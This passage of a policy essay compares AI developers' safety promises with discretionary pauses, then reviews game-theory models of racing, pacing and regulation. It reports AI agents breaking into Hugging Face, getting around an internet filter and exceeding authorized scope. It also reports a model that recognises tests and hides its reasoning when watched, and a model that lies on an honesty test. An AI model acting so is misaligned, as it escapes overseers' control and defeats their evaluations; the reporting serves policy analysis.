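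xAI, now called SpaceXAI, set the clearest numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after a deadline it had accepted at an international summit in Seoul, it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. The test checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it states when asked neutrally. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in systems that act on their own, as coding agents do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%.

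This limit was lax, since it allowed a model to lie in nearly half of the test cases, but its precision made the breach easy to see. If xAI had promised only "adequate honesty", nobody could have said with confidence that it had broken its word. xAI still released the model and faced no penalty.

The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases are weak evidence of how often companies keep their promises. But they show the same problem at several companies. Each one interpreted its own rule when a strict reading would have delayed a product.

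### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI held back more than it ever had under a published commitment.

OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, which prepares the models for release, a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Rodriguez connects the decision to the discovery that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking, and calls it expensive and admirable.

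The same discretion also allowed OpenAI to release Astra despite safety testers' doubts. The testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that someone was reading it. Developers judge a model's safety largely from its behavior in tests and its written reasoning, so both findings weakened the evidence that Astra was safe. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring positive evidence of safety would have delayed the release. OpenAI had no such rule, so it could weigh the testers' doubts against its other goals.

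A second pause followed within weeks. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI acted after its agents had done something they shouldn't have.

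OpenAI also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to halt the model to September 28 and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. According to Reuters, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

This is one of the best examples in favor of discretion. A general capability score like the ECI wouldn't measure a tendency to exceed instructions, so the invented formula would have required nothing extra. People saw the problem in the test results and acted on it. But OpenAI hadn't told anyone beforehand how bad such results would have to be before it acted, so its rivals can't predict what it would do next time and have little reason to show restraint in return.

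OpenAI also moved resources. In September, its research chief, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing power to safety. OpenAI almost certainly has at least four times as much computing power as it had in July 2023, so 5% of the current total is at least as much as the 20% it pledged then. It reportedly couldn't deliver on that pledge, but seems to have found as much computing power three years later without one. The summer's incidents probably explain this better than any advantage of not having a rule, and the next budget decision could reverse the shift.

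### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's restraint was less closely tied to particular incidents. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The quotation appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company. If Amodei's account is right, this is the longest delay in either record, and Anthropic began it the same month it dropped its promise to pause.

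A month before that statement, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Limits on the rate of progress would require coordination with other companies and governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others check what you do isn't the same as slowing down.

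Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the whole industry and described voluntary actions the company had already taken. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He said the company would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January.

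Anthropic used the time to move more staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees to this work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, more than 100 others were following, including senior technical leaders. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total shows how much work there was to do, but not how many of the issues were serious.

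Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 ECI points if the frontier rises 14 points a year, and about 3.3 points at the steeper slope that METR reportedly found for Anthropic's own models. By Greenblatt's rough equation, raising safety's share of research computing power from 5% to 25% makes a year's worth of progress take about six weeks longer if no staff move. Anthropic's single decision to pause therefore delayed it by at most about as much as a year under a 25% share would. The actual delay is shorter because smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

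Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But his September essay said that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But there is some reason to believe the company. The document it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed slower progress among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would have exposed Anthropic to legal liability.

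The share price isn't much help in judging the cost. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But the delay had been public for a month, and index funds were buying the stock that day because their index was adding it.

Customers noticed little at first, because Anthropic kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on November 19. It has since also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If that pause lasts, it could cost more than the training delay, because Anthropic earns nothing from a finished model it can't sell.

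Within nine months of giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic put off training its next generation of models until its alignment and security were good enough. The delay looks a lot like what the old pause clause would have required, but without the clause Anthropic could set the standard itself and plan for about six weeks. Under the clause, a similar shortfall might have lasted six weeks or two years, and the company would have had to wait either way. Anthropic could bear a six-week delay but perhaps not a two-year one, which helps explain why a company might drop such a promise and then partly keep it.

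Anthropic announced a small new rule on the same day. For 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. The aim is to keep AI systems from speeding up their own improvement beyond anyone's control. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may grow. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

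How much the wait delays research depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which researchers can keep using in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make capability research 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do what takes just under 12 days with the new one, so they would lose a little over two days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 10 to 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, they would lose 7 days in the 14-day wait and 30 to 45 days in the longer one. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive, without revision, as AI contributes more to its own development, although a 14-day wait is a very mild version of it.

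Enforcement depends on telling capability research apart from safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which is which. Embedded evaluators could in principle check its decisions, but Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR's abandoned check on how Anthropic divides its computing power suggests that limited access is a real obstacle to such checks.

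### Comparing the two records

| Case | Trigger | Size | Duration | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commitments** | | | | |
| OpenAI's superalignment pledge | None | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023; reportedly not delivered | Four years promised; team dissolved after about ten months | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause clause | Capability without matching safeguards | Pause in training or release | September 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
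| Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests, under that policy | Internal warning about biological weapons | Release of one model | Almost a week | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Rival's high-risk release without comparable safeguards | Lower requirements, but still above the rival's | Since April 2025 | OpenAI |
| xAI's honesty limit | Lying more than 50% of the time on MASK | No deployment | One week until a release above the limit | xAI |
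| Anthropic's 14-day wait | New model that advances the frontier | No use in capability research | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
| **Discretion** | | | | |
| Mythos held back | Anthropic's own judgment | One model | February to June 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Some reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run on hold until August 28 | OpenAI |
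| OpenAI's September pause | Misbehavior by agents | Training, evaluation and use with tools for the most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in its safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results in internal tests | One planned release | No new date announced | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's shift of computing power | Probably the summer's incidents | 5% to 10% of computing power | Unclear | OpenAI |
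| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's own judgment | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

The last column hardly varies. In every case, the company that made the decision could reverse it without anyone else's consent, so the table compares unenforced promises with voluntary decisions. It can't show how developers would behave under a rule with penalties. What happened to the 20% pledge and the pause clause is good evidence against relying on a company's word, but the argument for rules in the race and bargaining models depends instead on a penalty for abandoning them, which these promises mostly lacked.

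On a quick reading, the table also makes discretion look better than it is. A broken promise gets noticed because people can compare the company's conduct with a text. Executives who consider a delay and decide against it rarely say so, and no watchdog can list those decisions. The visible record of discretion therefore consists mostly of cases where a company chose restraint. Astra's release is an exception only because the testers' doubts became public. Kept promises can also be hard to see, since safeguards that are ready on time cause no delay, but outsiders can at least check a published promise.

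Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for nearly all the cases. A dozen decisions by so few companies can't establish how often either approach succeeds. The decisions also aren't independent of each other. The Hugging Face attack influenced OpenAI's pauses, and Amodei named it as one of two reasons for calling on the industry to slow down. Without that attack, the table might list far fewer discretionary decisions.

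Waiting for an incident before slowing down also works only if the first serious incident is mild enough to learn from. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a developer that waits may slow down too late to prevent damage on that scale.

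## Can rivals keep to a rule without an enforcer?

The companies that broke or dropped their safety promises answered mostly to themselves. Rivals might still discipline each other without a court or regulator. A rule is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a breach.

In the earlier payoff table, two developers that choose only once both give 5% to safety, but real developers choose again every few months. Suppose both give 25% until either gives less, and then both give 5% for good. A developer that complies gets a payoff of 3 in every round, while one that cheats gets 4 once and 2 from then on. If each round counts for a fraction q of the one before it, complying is better as long as q is above one half.

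This treats every round alike. In a real race, a developer that cheats may keep the lead it gains, and the danger grows as capability advances faster than safety.

### A race against a moving threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both effects. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. Each firm's capability grows at its chosen speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It then strikes at a hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits. A hazard rate of 0.08 a year means about a 7.7% chance of disaster within a year.

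A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally.

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two tied firms race up to the threshold and then keep level with it as it rises at speed g. A firm that falls behind races to catch up. A leader either waits for the other firm at once or first races some distance above the threshold, whichever gives the leader a higher payoff.

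Whether joint pacing pays more than joint racing takes only a few lines to derive if the hazard is constant above the threshold. A profit stream that starts at 1, grows at rate k and loses value at rate d is worth 1/(d − k). Two firms that start level on the threshold and pace forever have profits growing at g(α − β), and they discount the future at a rate r, so

value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

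If they race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the chance of disaster adds λ to the rate at which future profits lose value:

value of racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. The discount rate cancels out, so impatience doesn't affect this comparison when the hazard is constant.

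If r = 0.2, α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, all per year and invented for illustration, the cutoff hazard is 0.05 and pacing is worth 6.67. At a hazard of 0.08, racing is worth 5.56, so both firms prefer to pace. At a hazard of 0.02, racing is worth 8.33, so both prefer to race, even though that hazard still means an 18% chance of disaster over ten years.

### Better for both is not enough

Even at a hazard of 0.08, pacing isn't automatically an equilibrium. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, if one firm raced while the other kept pacing regardless, the racing firm's prospects would be worth 12.5, nearly double the 6.67 from pacing. But if the rival saw the breach at once and started racing too, they would be worth only 5.56.

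The threat works only if the rival would really carry it out. Racing has to be an equilibrium in its own right, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this requires a hazard of at most (1 − g)α. Consider a leader on the threshold whose rival races no matter what. If the leader slows to speed g for a moment, it avoids the hazard λ for that moment but permanently gives up some capability, which costs it profit at a rate of (1 − g)α. Above that cutoff the leader would rather slow down, so nobody should believe a threat to race forever. The cutoff is 0.15 in the example, which gives three ranges:

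| Hazard per year | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.05** | Equilibrium | Not sustainable |
| **0.05 to 0.15** | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| **Above 0.15** | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In the lowest range, no threat can keep the firms pacing, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. In the highest range, the firms keep pacing even without the threat of endless racing.

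A rule could matter most in the middle range, since the firms may end up in either equilibrium and both prefer pacing. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress harms a firm more. Remarks by the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic fit this range. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favor a pause if everyone else paused.

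The simplest self-enforcing rule for the middle range is a grim trigger: both firms pace until either deviates, and then both race forever. With more general profit functions, the rule works only if each firm does better by pacing than by racing at every later capability level. If both firms can foresee a level at which one of them will prefer to race, the rule may fail long before they reach it.

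A grim trigger is also unforgiving. After a brief breach, both firms might prefer to return to pacing, so they could renegotiate instead of carrying out the threat of endless racing. A firm that misread its rival's progress could start the race by mistake. The pacing strategy is more forgiving, because a firm that has fallen behind races only until it catches up, and if the leader waits, the two can resume pacing together. It is also an equilibrium throughout the middle range.

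Firms that start too late may not pace at all. If two firms are tied above the threshold and pause, they stay exposed to the hazard until safety catches up, and their profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.08, the wait is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 19 months. If safety would take longer to catch up, both firms keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

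Self-enforcing cooperation isn't always safe, either. In part of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing, because they take turns at risky development. The condition is that r + λ is less than α, which holds in the example at a hazard of 0.08 (0.28 against 0.3). The firms in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so an agreement that suits them both may still be far too dangerous for everyone else.

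### Secret progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. But developers can keep a model to themselves for months, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of length L between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and is hidden from the rival.

A firm that breaks the rule can then race in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out, it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close if both race from then on. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is below a certain limit. In the example, the limits are:

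| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06** | 6.67 | 6.25 | About 8 months |
| **0.08** | 6.67 | 5.56 | About 26 months |
| **0.12** | 6.67 | 4.55 | About 82 months |

The rule is most likely to break down when the hazard is only slightly above the cutoff, because the punishment then does the cheater little harm. When the hazard is above 0.15, pacing continues however long the lag is.

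This gives developers a selfish reason to admit embedded evaluators. A firm that lets outsiders report its internal progress shortens the lag, which makes it easier for the rival to keep pacing. The benefit depends on how much access the evaluators get. The model also understates the problem by assuming that hidden systems are harmless, when systems can do damage before release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did while still in testing.

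### Permanent stops and distrust

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a different kind of restraint. Two firms develop at a fixed speed until each stops for good. The hazard comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both have stopped. The firms keep the profits from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. With the same kind of profit function as before, the firms stop when the hazard reaches α. If α is 0.3, that is about a 26% chance of disaster within a year, so even with perfect information the firms stop late.

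Even this limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses profit and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, however, the average delay must exceed 15 years for this to happen, with a hazard of 1 a year. A delay that long is implausible, so delay alone need not remove the limit.

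Distrust does more damage. Each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever the danger. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational rather than this type below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria. Above 17%, two rational firms will probably stop. At 50%, the chance that they never stop is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because racing is almost suicidal in this example.

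Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for both firms to stop. A firm that expects to find out quickly may prefer to keep racing until it has confirmation, and if both do this, neither stops. In the paper's example, with about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, the firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, but not if it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years. If it takes less than 7 months, the rival can respond soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that a large one would support.

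Real pauses, such as Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, are reversible. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this removes the limit on the race, because firms may keep racing if they expect their rivals to resume. But the threat of resuming can also support an earlier stop. If models already built stay dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from increasing further, so a firm has no reason to stop when the hazard is high but constant.

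### Promises with sanctions

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms punish a breach only by racing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize, who can promise to act safely and then face sanctions if they break the promise. Unsafe development is faster by a factor s, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster.

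If both rivals act unsafely, they win prizes s times as fast but keep each one only if no disaster occurs. This makes them jointly better off if the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/s. Above that level, both would do better to act safely, but competition still favors unsafe development until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, individual and joint interests conflict when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

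Each developer follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct if both commit | Conduct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signs and complies** | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Signs, complies and punishes** | Yes | Safe, and slows a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| **Signs and cheats** | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Stays out and acts safely** | No | – | Safe |
| **Stays out and acts unsafely** | No | – | Unsafe |

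Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. They compare voluntary commitments with blanket punishment, which applies to unsafe development whether or not anyone made a promise.

Blanket punishment does worst when the risk is low and sanctions hurt their target a lot and the punisher little. It then pushes developers to act safely even though they would jointly earn more by acting unsafely. Commitments avoid this because a developer that made no promise faces no sanction.

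In the conflict range, commitments do better when sanctions are weak, for instance when punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as the cheater. The main reason is that signers act safely only towards other signers, so a developer that doesn't sign can't exploit their caution. If sanctions are too weak, though, some developers sign and then cheat.

In the main version of the model, developers punish each other, and each punishment slows the punisher down. Those who sign and comply but never punish can avoid this slowdown by leaving punishment to others. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing, but the model leaves out the institution's costs. Both versions also assume that somebody notices the cheating. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could secure compliance, or that punishment could target a violator's public reputation. Contracts would still require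 an enforcer, because a court has to back them.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This may be roughly right for a faulty product, and if it holds, the freedom to stay out is harmless. But if an unsafe developer could cause a catastrophe that also harms the signers and everyone else, the case for letting it stay out mostly disappears.

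People also may not respond to risk as the model predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment with the same speed advantage, and a 90% risk deterred participants no better than a 60% risk, although only the 60% risk falls in the conflict range.

### When only one developer adopts a rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that is behind can't reduce it by slowing down. Its restraint can even backfire, because a leader is less willing to wait for a rival that will take longer to catch up.

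Whether a leader slows down depends on how its rival will respond. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the pace of safety while the other firm catches up. If the other firm then keeps to that pace too, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If it keeps racing, the leader's prospects are worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race.

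Under more general competition in Gan's model, rivals slow down only somewhat when one company adopts the research share that would be best for all the companies jointly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. A company that halves its research share from 50% to 25% reaches the end of the transition about four months later, which is about as long as one company typically keeps the top ECI score.

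Gan is equally doubtful about agreements that don't cover speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

A developer with a large lead can pause alone for longer before a rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leading country whose rival is six months behind and gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival stops receiving new ideas and needs 12 months to catch up. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause. These figures depend on the assumption that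 the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the transition. And if the rival has as much computing power as the leader, which is closer to the situation of the leading AI companies, it catches up in only 4.4 months.

The effect of restraint also depends on when it slows the leader. In this model, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on the models used for research makes the leader safer but raises global risk if the other country keeps racing. Both slow the leader mainly towards the end, when the rival can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. A formula that demands much more safety investment as capability rises could have the same drawback as the ceiling if only one side follows it.

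### Adding a condition

An unconditional rule can lead rivals to adopt it too if they mainly need reassurance, as they do when the 3s in the earlier payoff table become 5s. With the original payoffs, the rule only gives rivals an advantage in every round.

A developer can limit its loss by making its commitment conditional. Suppose both developers are at 5% and one offers to give 25% for a single round, and to continue only if its rival follows. It gets 1 instead of 2 in the first round. If the rival follows, it gets 3 instead of 2 in every later round. At q = 0.9, the offer is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 11% likely to follow. The rival also has a reason to do so, because if it stays at 5%, it gets 4 for only one round.

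A conditional promise works only if someone is willing to go first. If both developers promise to give 25% to safety as soon as the other does, both can keep their promises while giving 5% indefinitely. One of them has to start with restraint and withdraw it if the other doesn't respond. Short opening steps limit what the first developer loses if the other doesn't follow. Anthropic's six-week delay can be read as such a step, though the company didn't make any extension depend on its rivals' conduct. The pause clause it dropped had no such condition either.

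A conditional rule also works only if the response to a breach comes in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to pause, and either can restart if it catches the other advancing in secret. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1 in an open race. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under 2.5.

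But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret breakout takes less and less time. The rival's catch-up time shrinks from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and to 5.7 after two. Detecting a breach in time therefore requires more monitoring, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what either side gains from the agreement. The agreement can last almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but the countries can't sustain it even at the start if monitoring costs twice as much. A condition that is easy to enforce on the day of signing may therefore be too expensive to enforce two years later, even if nobody has cheated.

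### More than two firms and safety that costs money

The main results on self-enforcing restraint come from models with two players, while the frontier has about five large developers. Fudenberg and Koh say that, with perfect information, the limit on the race extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops expects those remaining to follow. That requires every firm to trust every other. Under a grim trigger, a single breach also ends restraint for all five. The other firms can't target only the offender by changing their pace, because any firm that races raises the danger for everyone.

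The firms must also agree on how large the danger is. If one thinks the hazard is 0.08 and the other thinks it is 0.02, the first prefers joint pacing and the second prefers to race, even though both have the same information about each other's models.

How well the threat of disaster keeps firms pacing depends on who would suffer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster wipes out both firms, but an AI accident might bankrupt one developer and leave its rivals unharmed, or mostly hurt people who own no shares in any of them. Either outcome would weaken the firms' reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

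The pacing model's most important gap for rules on safety investment is that safety progresses by itself. Firms choose how fast to develop but can't spend anything to raise g. But in Gan's model, safety knowledge comes from the companies' own research, as much of it does in practice.

Faster safety progress would help the firms cooperate. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the worked example, pacing beats racing at any hazard above 0.03 instead of 0.05, and pacing is worth 7.69 to each firm instead of 6.67. Both firms get that benefit, whoever pays for the research. If the research costs 1.5, it is worth funding because the two firms together gain about 2.05, but neither will pay for it alone because each gains only 1.03. Two rivals could therefore keep to an agreed pace and still spend too little on the safety research that determines how fast they can go.

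## What happens when the law sets the minimum?

If two developers would both gain from more safety research but neither will pay for it alone, they can ask a legislature to make them both pay. In the earlier payoff table, a legal minimum of 25% and a fine of more than 1 point for giving less are enough to make both comply.

Each developer ends up 1 point better off than without the law, so it should be willing to accept up to 1 point of burden from inspections and paperwork to get it. The law is a commitment device that neither developer could create alone. But a minimum that covers the wrong firms can make a product less safe than no minimum.

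### Minimums on one firm or on two

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study two firms in a supply chain. One makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use. A regulator first announces any minimum safety levels. The firms then bargain over how to split the revenue. After that, the maker invests in safety, and then the specialist adds to the maker's work.

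In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and a firm that adds x to that level pays x². If the firms split the revenue evenly, each gains 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds. Its marginal cost, 2x, reaches 0.5 at x = 0.25, so each firm stops there. The final safety level is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Both would do better if each added 0.3, since the final level would be 0.6 and each would earn 0.21. But the specialist moves last. Once the maker has invested 0.3, the specialist earns slightly more (0.2125) by adding only 0.25. That leaves the maker with 0.185, less than it would have had without a deal. The maker foresees this, so it doesn't invest the extra 0.05.

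A law can rescue the deal by requiring the maker to reach 0.3 and the specialist to bring the finished product to 0.6. Both firms then earn 0.21. Laufer and colleagues prove that a small enough pair of increases like this benefits both firms under any split that gives each some revenue. Higher minimums of 0.5 and 1 double the final safety level and raise each firm's profit to 0.25, but with an even split, the firms no longer benefit once the minimums reach 0.75 and 1.5.

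If the law covers only the specialist, a minimum of 0.49 leads the maker to stop investing, even though the firms reach 0.5 without any law. Before the law, a maker that invested nothing would have earned only 0.125, because the specialist would still have added just 0.25. Under the law, the specialist has to reach 0.49 however little the maker contributes, so the maker invests nothing and earns 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work, and its profit falls to 0.0049.

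| Legal minimum | Maker's safety level | Final safety level | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| **0.49 for the specialist** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| **0.3 for the maker** | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| **0.3 for the maker, 0.6 for the specialist** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| **0.5 for the maker, 1 for the specialist** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

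The loss of safety is tiny in this example, but it can be larger. With an even split, the formulas imply that any specialist-only minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the final safety level to that minimum, so the worst such law reduces safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 can't reduce safety.

The firms might also agree on a different split once they know about the law. If they choose the split that maximizes their combined profit under the 0.49 minimum, the maker takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, while the specialist only breaks even. The final level is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 cases of a larger game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They found that regulation could backfire there too, when the specialist's minimum was just below the unregulated level.

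These results assume that customers pay for safety. If they pay nothing for protection against a catastrophe, neither firm invests in it without a law. A weak minimum then can't make things worse, but a stricter one makes both firms poorer, so they have no reason to welcome it. The firms in the model are also partners, not rivals. The third row of the table, a minimum for the maker alone, is probably the closest to a law on frontier developers. It raises safety, but the maker loses a little and its customer gains.

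### Standards, waiting periods and promises

A law can also regulate when developers release a model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The preprint is not peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete.

Two developers each decide when to release a model. More development time makes the model better and safer, with diminishing returns, but the first to release gets a larger share of the market (70% in the main example). A developer without a rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, and the best release time for society is 2.64. Two rivals both release at 0.38, because each wants to release just before the other.

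| Policy | Release time | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting period of half of 0.38** | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| **No policy** | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| **Tax equal to the harm** | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| **Credible promises to wait** | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| **Minimum quality standard** | 2.64 | 0.705 |

A minimum quality standard works best because a developer gains nothing by rushing a model it can't release. Voluntary promises work nearly as well, but only if each developer can see when the other breaks its promise and can punish it for doing so. Otherwise, both developers ignore their promises.

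Surprisingly, a mandatory waiting period makes matters worse. In this version, a developer declares its model finished, can't change it during the wait, and then releases it. Drug companies similarly can't reformulate a drug while regulators are reviewing it. Qi argues that developers would declare their models finished earlier to release them on the same date as before. With a wait of 0.19, they would stop work at 0.19 instead of 0.38. The model's quality would fall from about 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the harm from releasing it would rise by nearly half.

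That conclusion doesn't follow from Qi's own payoff formula. A wait that applies to both developers delays every possible release by the same amount. This reduces every payoff by the same percentage, so it can't change the best time to declare a model finished. Both developers would still stop work at 0.38, and the model they release at 0.57 would be no better or worse than without the wait.

The reasoning is more convincing if only one developer has to wait. If an American company had to wait 90 days and its foreign rival did not, the American company would have to finish its model 90 days sooner to release it first, and the model it froze would be less safe. The argument depends on the freeze, because Qi accepts that a waiting period improves the model if the developer can keep working on it.

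The assumption that a better model is safer is also doubtful. It is reasonable for errors and weak safeguards, which more work tends to fix, but the formulas proposed for safety investment mostly address dangers that grow as developers make models more capable.

### What current law requires

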